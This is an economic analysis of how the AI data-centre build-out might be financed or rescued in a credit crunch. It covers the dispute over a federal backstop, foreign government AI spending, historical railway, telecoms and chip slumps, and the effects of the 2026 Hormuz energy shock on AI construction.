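Security policy can also make equipment scarcer. In August 2026 the US government tightened restrictions on some foreign-made power equipment, partly because AI data centres use so much of it.

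The Federal Reserve could act faster than any of these programmes. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to businesses outside banking in an emergency, with the Treasury's approval. Since 2010 it has had to do so through programmes open to many borrowers, and it may not lend to insolvent ones. It therefore couldn't create a programme just to rescue OpenAI, but it could support the bond market in which the tech giants borrow. In March 2020 it promised to buy corporate bonds, and companies sold record amounts of them before it had bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion. The Federal Reserve has not used this power for AI, and the resolution by Casar (2026) opposes using it to rescue insolvent AI companies or their lenders.

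Ordinary interest-rate cuts would do less, especially for chips. If borrowing rates fell from 7% to 5%, the yearly payment would fall by 15% on a 20-year loan for a building but by only 5% on a five-year loan for servers.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

OpenAI had asked for government help for months before the question became a public dispute. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, set out the sequence in a letter to Altman. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for tax credits and loans for firms building AI infrastructure. On 27 October it asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could guarantee financing for data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment,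 Friar answered, "Exactly."

Friar soon retracted the remark, saying the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). By 7 November officials had said that the administration had no plans for a backstop, Bloomberg reported in *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

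Warren noticed that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not loans or guarantees for the whole industry. Those would also help OpenAI, which had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years when its revenue was running at $20 billion a year.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised there would be no federal bailout. According to Storyboard18, an Indian business site, Sacks reasoned that the country had several leading AI companies, so others would replace any that failed. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, agreed that nothing in the tech industry is "too big to fail". This argument is convincing if one developer loses out to better competitors, who could hire its staff and take over its computing contracts. But in a credit crunch, the competitors might be short of money too.

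The government has not announced a general backstop since then, but critics think it has been providing one piecemeal. West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a Senate committee in June that AI firms "are quietly getting what they asked for". West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, listed the Three Mile Island loan, $1 billion of AI funding in the 2025 tax law, federal land for data centres and government help with exports. These measures make AI cheaper or easier to expand, but none would repay a data centre's lenders if its tenant went bankrupt, which a backstop would have to do.

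Nvidia came closer to the role that Friar had described. In July 2026 it was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the Ohio site, which could cost more than $500 billion including the chips. By August it had cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). If the most profitable company in the industry won't guarantee the full amount during a boom, a government is one of the few institutions that could guarantee it.

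What politicians promise before a crisis is weak evidence of what they would do in one. On 29 September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a bank rescue, and share prices fell by almost 9% that day. Four days later the House passed a revised version. Lawmakers feared that companies would be unable to pay their staff if the banks failed. The failure of a neocloud would frighten them much less, so they would be more likely to rescue its lenders than the neocloud itself.

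Rescuing lenders would not necessarily restart construction. The United States saved its largest banks in 2008, but builders started about 550,000 homes in 2009, down from 900,000 the year before, and the number stayed near 600,000 for two more years. Banks that had just lost money on housing did not want to finance more of it. The carmakers fared better because the government also put about $80 billion into them and their finance companies. A government would probably have to support AI companies just as directly to keep the AI build-out going.

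### What other governments have promised

A paper by Chatham House (2026), a foreign-policy institute in London, describes growing interest in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Many governments have announced large sums for it, but the totals often include several years of spending, private money that officials hope to attract, and support for ordinary chip factories.

China's government already pays for much of the country's AI build-out. In mid-2025, analysts at Bank of America estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with the government supplying about 400 billion ($56 billion). China's best-known state chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) of capital, but it will invest that over many years, mostly in chip production.

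In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a €200 billion plan to which private investors had pledged €150 billion. It includes €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2024 Japan promised ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030, of which about ¥4 trillion would be loans, investments and guarantees, not subsidies. South Korea has announced a fund of 150 trillion won (over $100 billion) for advanced industries over five years. It expects about half to come from private investors and has earmarked about 30 trillion won for AI. Its 2026 budget includes roughly 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, which is a better guide to what it can pay in a year.

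Japan is also helping to pay for American AI by funding the power supply for the Ohio site under a trade deal with the United States, according to Gardizy and colleagues. A government that needs American military protection may keep such a promise even in a recession, although it would then have less to spend at home.

The Gulf states invest through funds that their governments own or control. MGX, a fund in Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and the United Arab Emirates is building an AI campus planned for 5 gigawatts, though its first stage is only 0.2 gigawatts. In 2025 the Emirates also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but that covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI. In many recessions these funds could buy cheaply while other investors were selling. They would be less dependable in an energy shock that stopped the Gulf's own exports,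 and the Gulf states also have damage from the 2026 war to repair.

The Asian and European governments' spending comes to roughly $80 billion a year. That includes $56 billion for China, $7 billion for South Korea, about $11 billion for Japan and $5 billion for the European gigafactories. The Japanese and European figures assume that those governments spread their promised funding evenly over six and five years, respectively. The total is about a ninth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026.

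### How large a rescue would have to be

The table compares possible rescues with earlier American programmes. The Manhattan Project and Apollo figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The 2026 shares are based on an assumed US GDP of $33 trillion.

| Programme or spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | under $1 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | about $3 billion | 0.4% |
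| Main bank rescue law of 2008, amount authorised | $700 billion | 4.7% |
| Main bank rescue law of 2008, amount paid out | $443 billion | 3.0% |
| Capital spending by four tech giants, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |
| J.P. Morgan's $1.4 trillion remainder, per year | $280 billion | 0.8% |
| $200 billion of Pentagon lending, per year over five years | $40 billion | 0.1% |

Replacing even a fifth of the four companies' spending would take as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Pentagon's lending office couldn't lend that much even if it stopped lending for drones and minerals and lent only to AI companies.

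But a rescue would not have to replace all of the funding. If lenders supply about 40% of it, as two estimates suggest, replacing their entire share would take about $290 billion a year, close to J.P. Morgan's figure. Loan guarantees would cost less at first. With an expected loss of 10%, Congress would have to provide $29 billion to guarantee $290 billion of loans.

The 2008 rescue shows that the United States can authorise much larger sums within weeks. However, that money went mainly into banks and other companies whose value recovered, and the government got most of it back. Chips bought in a crash would lose much of their value within five years whether or not the economy recovered. The build-out also needs new money every year, so Congress would have to keep approving support after the first panic had passed.

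Ordinary industrial policy is much slower. The CHIPS Act, which offered about $39 billion in grants for chip factories, became law in August 2022. The government took 27 months to complete one of the largest awards, to TSMC. If it took that long to fund data centres, the recession might be over before most of the money arrived.

### Public budgets in a recession

A recession would strain public budgets just as AI companies asked for help. Tax revenue falls when people earn less, and spending on unemployment benefits rises. The federal deficit grew from 3.1% of GDP in 2008 to 9.8% in 2009. In 2025, without a recession, it was already almost 6%. Another increase of about that size would bring it to more than 12%, or about $4 trillion a year.

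Compared with that, $290 billion for AI would be affordable if investors were willing to lend to the government. They usually are willing in a recession, when they want safe assets and the central bank is cutting interest rates. The 2026 energy shock makes this less certain, because expensive fuel raises inflation, and long-term government bond yields were already high in several rich countries. About a third of American federal debt comes due within a year. If the government had to refinance $10 trillion at rates one percentage point higher, it would pay another $100 billion a year in interest, more than three times the $29 billion needed for the guarantees.

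Bond buyers can quickly limit a government, as they did in Britain in 2022. Prime Minister Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without explaining how to pay for them. Bond yields rose so sharply that the Bank of England had to intervene, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. The United States has more freedom because investors around the world hold dollars. Japan, whose public debt is more than twice its yearly output, would have to be more careful than South Korea, whose debt is about half of its output.

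AI companies would also have to compete with voters for government help. Casar's resolution calls for support to go to "all harmed Americans instead". A government that was cutting other programmes would find it hard to defend loans to companies worth trillions of dollars, especially if voters blamed AI for expensive electricity or lost jobs. Help described as military spending would probably face less resistance, but it would also be tied to military priorities.

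### Letting investors lose

Casar's resolution would send insolvent AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy. A court would reorganise their debts or sell their assets, so shareholders and lenders would bear the losses. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, also opposes a bailout, and thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares, if the government does help a company.

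Ramzanali wants governments to buy some of the data centres that a crash leaves stranded and turn them into a public cloud. If neoclouds and the separate companies that own leased sites go bankrupt, courts might auction their buildings and chips at a steep discount. The national laboratories, which already run large computers for scientists, could buy these assets and offer the capacity through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to bid up the prices.

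The programme would need much more money than its designers planned for. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full version over six years. If a stranded one-gigawatt data centre sold for a quarter of its original $44 billion cost, that budget would buy about 0.24 gigawatts of it and leave nothing for electricity or staff. The government would also have to outbid tech giants that still had cash, which would probably bid for the sites with the best power connections. A stranded site might also be a finished building with no chips in it.

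If it worked, a public cloud would keep existing chips in use but would do little to add new ones. Ramzanali also wants Congress to separate the ownership of AI models and data centres, and to ban chip makers and cloud companies from investing in their own customers if such deals help cause the crash. Ramzanali argues that the profits would instead go to shareholders, many of whom might reinvest in AI through more diversified portfolios. That could make the industry safer in the long run, but shareholders who had just lost money would be unlikely to reinvest quickly.

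Mark MacCarthy suggests in Tech Policy Press that public agencies look into buying distressed power equipment. This would be safer to buy than chips, because a power station lasts for decades and can serve homes and factories if AI companies never return. MacCarthy also wants regulators to stop utilities from charging households for equipment that AI companies no longer need.

### Whether an American crash would favour China

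The strongest political argument for a rescue is that the United States could lose to China without one. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how this might happen. American companies short of money would raise their prices and turn to military contracts. Chinese companies, with state funding and cheap open models, would win customers in developing countries, who would find it hard to switch later.

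Part of this scenario looks doubtful. Computing would probably become cheaper in a crash, so American companies could lower their prices instead. The article also assumed that language models had reached a plateau, but they improved greatly in 2026. Chinese technology companies have shareholders and foreign customers, so a worldwide recession would hurt them too, even if the state kept paying for data centres.

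China also has far less computing capacity than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. If American capacity then stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over two years. If China's capacity grew by 50% a year instead, it would take four years.

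China's main difficulty in growing that fast is getting enough chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had expected to ship ten times as many H100s in 2024, and most of Huawei's chips were less powerful. More state money can pay for factories, but export controls keep Chinese chip makers from buying the most advanced manufacturing machines, and a crash in the United States would not remove that obstacle.

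The computing gap matters less for the spread of Chinese models than for the race to build the best ones. A company in Kenya or Brazil can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own chips, without using a data centre in China. Chatham House's argument is therefore more persuasive about which country's models people use than about which country leads in research.

A crash could narrow the American lead over China if it led the government to let Nvidia sell more chips there. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. With fewer American orders, Nvidia would have more chips to spare and a stronger reason to ask for wider permission. Chatham House thinks the government might instead tighten export controls to protect the American lead. Nvidia would then lose Chinese sales during a slump at home and have less money to support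 the neoclouds and developers that depend on it.

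## What happened to earlier infrastructure booms when the money ran out

In earlier infrastructure booms, a loss of confidence cut construction far more than it cut use. Builders' spending often fell by more than half within a few years, while customers kept using what was already built. Investment in British railways, for example, fell by 78% between 1847 and 1852, but the railways' revenue rose by 79%.

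The table compares seven slumps. The British figures come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history by a University of Minnesota mathematician who studies technology bubbles. The American railway figures measure new track and come from Poor's Manual, the industry's yearbook. The figures on chip-factory equipment and chip sales come from the trade bodies SEMI and WSTS.

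| Boom and peak year | Size at peak | Fall | Return to old peak | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1839 | 2.0% of GDP | 56% in four years | 6 years | Track in service doubled |
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% of GDP | 78% in five years | Not until the 1860s | Revenue rose 79% |
| US railways, 1871 | Up to 6% of GDP | 77% in four years | 10 years | Track in service kept growing |
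| US telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% of GDP | About a third in three years | Most of a decade | Internet traffic rose sevenfold |
| Chip-factory equipment, 2007 | Under 0.1% of world output | 63% in two years | 4 years | Chip sales fell 11%, then set a record in 2010 |
| Chip sales, 2022 | 0.6% of world output | 8% in one year | 2 years | Sales of AI chips more than tripled |
| British AI research, 1973 | Tiny | No reliable total | About 10 years | Little commercial use to lose |

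### Railways in Britain and America

British railway companies invested £43.9 million in 1847. As a share of the economy, that was almost three times what Furman measured for American computing and data centres in 2026. Railway share prices had peaked in 1845, but investment kept rising because construction usually began about a year after Parliament approved a line and then took several years. Shareholders had also paid only a deposit at first, and the companies could demand the rest as work went on.

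New projects stopped much faster than work in progress. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. Yet investment in 1850 was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that investors had sunk so much money into the lines that they chose to finish them and earn a small return rather than abandon them and get nothing.

Britain's railway network grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 7,336 in 1852. Passengers and shippers benefited, but revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not fully recover until 1856. Investors had hoped for profits of 10% a year. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had once traded at £120 and were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

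Odlyzko said in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that hardly any finished railway lines stood unused, because revenue covered the running costs. The owners of AI chips would have the same reason to keep them running. Demand for rail eventually caught up. According to Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, rail traffic and revenue each grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900, while the network only tripled in length. Odlyzko estimates that a second wave of construction in the 1860s was about as large in real terms as the one in the 1840s, though smaller relative to the economy.

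The railway boom of the 1830s is closer in size to the AI build-out, and it ended much better. Investment fell by more than half between 1839 and 1843, but many of the lines made good profits once they opened, and by 1845 companies were investing more than ever. People later decided that the first crash had come too early. Odlyzko thinks this experience led investors in the 1840s to dismiss warnings that turned out to be right.

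Accounts differ on how much the crash of the late 1840s hurt the rest of the British economy. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, says that plunging railway investment caused "a nasty recession". Odlyzko considers the damage fairly mild, since the major banks escaped. His table describes 1848 as a year of depression but 1850 as prosperous, even though railway investment fell by almost half that year. The economy evidently recovered without a recovery in railway building. The 1848 depression also had other causes, including bad harvests, so the railways cannot account for all of it.

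The American slump of the 1870s was much worse for the wider economy. Roberts, in *AI and the railway mania*, puts railway investment at 6% of American GDP at its peak. Railway companies relied heavily on bonds, many of which they sold in Europe. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, setting off a panic. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts 65 months of contraction from that October, still the longest on its record.

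Railway building had begun to fall before the panic of 1873. Companies laid about 7,400 miles of track in 1871, 4,100 in 1873 and 1,700 in 1875. They didn't exceed the 1871 figure until 1881. Still, track in service grew by about 16% between the end of 1873 and the end of 1878, from roughly 70,000 to 82,000 miles.

Many bankrupt railways got new owners. Kshirsagar reports in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s. This concentration gave the owners a lot of power, but farmers could still use the railways to reach distant markets, and they kept most of the resulting gains.

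### How a wrong forecast filled the ground with fibre

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s was smaller than either railway boom. American telecoms companies invested $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of GDP, according to *Will data centers crash the economy?* (Smith, 2025). *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, by Richmond Fed economists Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), links the boom to new technology and new regulation, which made future demand very hard to predict.

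Many companies relied on a false belief that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) used traffic records in *Growth of the Internet* to show that by 1997 it was only doubling each year. They also calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second, day and night, a rate that few home connections could carry.

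The companies also confused internet traffic with all traffic on their networks. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private business lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Over four years at those rates, with the internet doubling annually, total demand would grow fourfold:

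0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

That matches the growth Odlyzko reports in *What caused the telecom crash*. Over the same period, companies laid enough cable to increase the length of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If the internet had really grown tenfold a year, demand would have risen about 1,000-fold and exceeded even this expansion. A company could therefore act sensibly on the false forecast and still build more than a hundred times the capacity needed.

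Users did not always fill the capacity that companies built, contrary to another popular belief. In 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its congested link to the United States and announced that usage had risen briskly. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily figures and found that traffic had grown by less than a third.

When investors lost confidence in 2000, equipment makers suffered much more than telecoms customers did. American businesses had cut their spending on communications equipment by about a third by 2003. Telecoms service revenue rose from $293 billion in 2000 to $302 billion in 2001, then fell to $294 billion in 2002. Over the three years to December 2003, traffic on American internet backbones rose from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month to an estimated 140,000–250,000, and the number of broadband lines almost quadrupled.

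The company 360networks built a transatlantic cable for $850 million, and it later sold for $18 million, about 2% of the construction cost. Running it cost $10 million a year. The new owner could charge very low prices and still make a profit, so rivals who had paid full price for their cables had trouble repaying their debts.

AI companies' forecasts could be wrong in the same way, but today's chips are in greater demand than fibre was in 2000. Most of the fibre was idle when the crash came, whereas AI companies were turning customers away in 2026. If AI investment collapsed for lack of credit while users still wanted more, AI would have much less spare capacity to absorb later growth than the internet had.

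### Two recent slumps in chips and data centres

Technology companies may cut construction even when they have plenty of cash. Google did not need to borrow during the financial crisis, and its revenue rose about 9% in 2009, but it still cut capital spending from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009. It spent $4.0 billion in 2010, although nearly half of that went to an office building in New York.

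Chip makers cut investment even more sharply relative to their sales. World chip sales fell by 11% between 2007 and 2009, from $256 billion to $226 billion, but spending on chip factory equipment fell by 63%, from about $43 billion to $16 billion. A factory owner with idle machines has no reason to order more, so a small drop in sales can stop most expansion. Sales reached a record $298 billion in 2010, a year before equipment spending passed its 2007 level.

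The slump of 2022 and 2023 was milder. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero to more than 5%, and technology shares fell sharply, but the United States avoided a recession. Meta lost about two-thirds of its market value in 2022 and cut its capital spending from $32 billion that year to $28 billion in 2023. Alphabet kept its capital spending at about $32 billion, and both companies spent much more in 2024.

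Total chip sales fell by 8% in 2023, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in the financial year that began that January. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large technology companies moved money from ordinary servers to AI chips. This is evidence that expensive credit need not stop a technology that companies badly want. But in 2023 AI was a small expense that these companies could increase by cutting others, and now that it is their largest, they may have little else to cut.

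### When lost money slowed research, and when it didn't

AI research has lost its funding twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a report for Britain's Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its supporters had promised. The government then withdrew most of its support, and only a few universities kept substantial AI groups. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a national plan for computing research. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a large speech recognition project in the mid-1970s.

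DARPA cut AI funding again in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from interviews with human specialists, but these were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases. Many ran on costly computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Sales of those machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work.

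These cuts slowed the field because researchers left and laboratories closed. The harm was greatest where everyone depended on one or two public agencies. Researchers at Bell Labs were able to train a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989 because AT&T, which was not bound by DARPA's priorities, paid for their work. Disappointing results also helped cause the cuts, so lack of money does not fully explain the slow progress that followed. A crash today would be different if investors withdrew while the models were still improving. AI also has far more paying customers now, though frontier research still depends on a few companies.

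The economic historian Alexander Field argues that technology can advance quickly even in a depression. His 2003 paper, *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, examines total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain. In the American private economy outside farming, it grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, faster than in the 1920s (2.0%) or from 1948 to 1973 (1.9%). Manufacturers' laboratories also grew, employing about 6,000 scientists and engineers in 1927, 11,000 in 1933 and 28,000 in 1940.

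Field thinks hardship itself forced some companies to become more efficient. In 1941 American railways carried slightly more freight than in 1929, with about a third fewer workers and a quarter fewer freight cars. This view resembles the argument that AI companies short of chips would find ways to get more from the ones they have.

Later research has weakened Field's claim. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) made new estimates that covered more industries and used better data on workers' skills. They found slower productivity growth before the war than Field had, and concluded that the 1930s did not have the fastest growth of the century. Even on their estimates, technical progress continued through the Depression.

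It is also unclear how well the 1930s apply to AI. A chemist in 1935 could do useful work with a modest laboratory, but developing a frontier AI model takes a huge amount of computing. The government built roads and dams throughout the decade, which helped private companies become more productive.

The Depression is the clearest case of customers using less of a new infrastructure. American power stations generated about 14% less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, mostly because factories had less work. Output did not pass its 1929 level until 1935, when the economy was still depressed. Kshirsagar notes that Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion, but power plants of that era lasted 40 to 50 years.

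### Whether the source of the money decides the damage

Many economists believe that a bust does more harm when banks or other lenders funded the boom. Shareholders bear their losses themselves, but a bank that loses money still owes its depositors in full. It may have to lend less to unrelated businesses, or sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks.

The main evidence comes from *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016), which uses data on 17 rich countries since 1870. The paper counts a price rise as a bubble if it was unusually large and prices later fell by at least 15%. It compares what happened to output per person after different recessions, leaving out the years from 2007 so that the global financial crisis would not dominate the results.

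In an ordinary recession, output per person fell about 1% in the first year and was about 7% above its starting level after five years. In a recession that followed a burst share bubble, it fell about 2% in the first year and was up about 4% after five. Fast growth in bank lending before the recession made no significant difference after share bubbles, but it made a large difference after housing bubbles. When heavy lending had accompanied a housing bubble, output per person was still below its starting level five years later.

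The researchers found that lending made housing busts worse, but did not find that it made share-price busts worse. They suggest this is because most home buyers need a mortgage, while few people borrow to buy shares. AI is harder to classify because its companies' shares are expensive, but bond investors and private funds also lend against data centres. The researchers measured bank credit, so their results don't show how a bust in private credit would spread.

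The telecoms bust also involved a lot of debt. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, published a commentary arguing that borrowing, rather than any fault in fibre, ruined the telecoms companies. Odlyzko blames the demand forecasts. Both were necessary, because the forecasts led companies to build cables that earned little, and the debt then bankrupted those companies. Yet the recession of 2001 was mild. Many of the losses fell on shareholders and bondholders, and the large banks could absorb their share.

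BIS's *Progress and peril*, published in June 2026, says that the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all ended in falling investment and economy-wide recessions. However, people remember these booms partly because they ended badly, so a list that included less famous booms might show better outcomes.

Whether the source of funding protects construction matters more for AI deployment, and the railways suggest that it doesn't. British investors bought shares, mostly with their own money, while American companies relied on bonds, and the wider economy suffered much more in America. Yet construction fell by almost the same proportion, 78% in money spent in Britain and 77% in miles laid in America. Two cases can't establish a rule, and the measures differ. But shareholders who have lost most of their savings are as unwilling to fund new projects as lenders who have stopped lending.

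### What would outlast the chips

Some people take comfort from past bubbles, in which investors lost money but everyone else gained a cheap network. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* bases this argument on the work of Carlota Perez, an economist at University College London. In Perez's theory, speculators pay to install a new technology, a crash ends the speculation, and a "golden age" follows in which people across the economy learn to use it. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applied the theory to the data-centre boom.

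Perez doubts that comparison. Railways, canals and electricity grids count as infrastructure in the theory because they let businesses reach many more customers. They also need a bubble, since investors have to complete a whole network before any of it makes much profit. Perez told Transformer that AI data centres are production capacity, more like "very expensive steel plants", because AI companies reach their customers through the existing internet.

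This is a good reason not to expect cheap data centres to produce a general boom like the one Britain had after its railway crash. It is a weaker reason to expect AI use to fall, since a bankrupt steel plant can keep making steel under a new owner. But it suggests that AI construction could stop faster than railway construction did. Railway shareholders kept paying because a half-finished line was of little use. An AI campus can serve customers when only half of it is built, so its owner can finish the current building and cancel the next.

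Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, raised a more practical objection, telling Transformer that AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years. Track and the ducts that hold fibre last for decades. The data centres' chips are also poor at ordinary computing, and many of the sites are far from users, in places where land and power are cheap. Kshirsagar estimates that the chips last just one to three years, and expected two-year-old H100s to be almost worthless in a bust in 2027. Continuing demand for H100s in 2026 makes that estimate look too low.

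Distance also matters less than Greenstein suggests. One reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin its answer. Users would hardly notice the extra delay in most uses other than live speech. A remote site built for training could therefore serve customers if its owner stopped training models.

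The buildings, land and grid connections would outlast several generations of chips. In a talk summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Video Now Available*, Greenstein said that the shell of a 150-megawatt data centre costs $2–4 billion and its hardware $5–15 billion. At the midpoints, the shell is about 23% of the total. In Epoch AI's figures, everything except the computing hardware makes up 32%. If these shares held for all of the roughly $730 billion that four tech giants expect to invest in 2026, $170–230 billion would go into long-lived assets. That is 0.5–0.7% of American GDP. Investment by the whole telecoms industry was 1.2% of GDP in 2000, but that figure includes short-lived electronics as well as cables.

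A grid connection could be the most valuable part of a failed project, because whoever bought the site could install new chips without spending years in the queue. Until someone could afford those chips, the building would have power but stand empty. *The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper (2026), also warns that AI hardware is so specialised that its most likely buyers are other AI companies, which would be short of money at the same time. Owners might have to sell at very low prices, and in the paper's model their losses grow with their debts.

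The short life of chips matters most in a long slump. The railway and telecoms slumps lasted longer than the roughly six years that Google expects its servers to remain useful. Suppose AI companies cut their annual compute purchases to 78% below the latest year's level, matching the fall in British railway investment, and kept them there. Because most of today's chips are new, installed compute would still grow by about 40% over four years. But as the chips from the boom wore out, it would fall to about 18% below its starting level by the end of the sixth year. Britain's railways did not have this problem, because track laid in 1847 was still in use decades later.

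If spending fell by 78% instead of compute, and performance per dollar kept rising by about 49% a year, the installed base would be about four times its starting size after six years. Rapid obsolescence is therefore partly an advantage, because owners who have to replace their chips can buy much better ones for the same money. But chip makers would have to keep improving their products through the slump, and in 2009 they cut spending on factory equipment far more than their sales had fallen.

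## What the energy shock and the credit squeeze of 2026 did to AI construction

AI companies kept building through two shocks in 2026. At the end of February, a war stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Then the amount of new debt that companies sold each month to finance AI fell by 80% between June and September. By early December, neither shock had visibly reduced chip sales or the tech giants' capital spending. But the credit squeeze had made borrowing far more expensive for the neoclouds and developers that depend on it, and they had not yet built most of what they had planned.

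### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the world lost access to about 10% of its oil, 20% of its liquefied natural gas (gas chilled for shipping) and a third of its helium. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could still export more than 5 million barrels of oil a day through pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz, but tankers had been carrying 20 million a day through it. Iran also attacked its neighbours, hitting Oracle and Amazon data centres. These did not run AI, though the damage interrupted some of Amazon's services. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the large campus under construction for OpenAI.

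On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire that would reopen the strait. Shipping had not recovered two days later, when Epoch AI published *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Epoch AI considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months and rated the danger to each part of the AI supply chain.

| Part of the supply chain | Main danger | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
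|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants in Asia | Expensive gas, lost helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Expensive energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Expensive energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income | High | Medium to high |

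Few power stations burn oil, so the price of gas mattered more to AI data centres than the price of oil. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but hardly moved in the United States, which has a disproportionate share of the world's AI data centres. American export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war, so foreign buyers couldn't outbid American power stations for more gas.

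The chip plants of Taiwan and South Korea looked more vulnerable. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors in Taiwan, and two of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Both places get 30–40% of their electricity from gas, which has to arrive by ship. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, a research group, estimated that a year-long closure might nearly quadruple European gas prices. But electricity is a small expense for a chip maker. Epoch AI calculated that TSMC's bill for 2024 was about $3 billion, or less than 3% of its revenue. Even a tenfold increase would have brought it to no more than 30% of revenue, and TSMC keeps over half of its revenue as operating profit.

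Rationing was a greater danger than high prices, because a chip maker can't buy electricity that the government has reserved for homes. Epoch AI expected both governments to cut off other industries before chip makers. Taiwan's government also said a major gas-producing country had promised to meet its needs. The United States had its own reasons to keep the plants running.

The loss of helium was larger in proportion, but chip makers got through the disruption. They use only about 24% of the world's supply, so the two-thirds that did not come from the Gulf could have met their needs almost three times over if other users had gone without. South Korea said its reserves would last through June, about four months after the war began. Those reserves gave Samsung and SK Hynix time to look for helium in the United States, which produces about as much as the Gulf.

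Higher energy prices could more easily deter the construction of new data centres in Europe and Asia. Epoch AI thought that an energy crunch that added 10–20% to a site's total cost could stop some projects, especially at neoclouds with thin margins. At American prices, electricity is about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost, so a 70% rise in the electricity price would add 5% to the total. Where electricity started out twice as expensive, the same rise would add about 9%, which is close to Epoch's range. Some of these projects might have moved to the United States if their owners could find sites with power.

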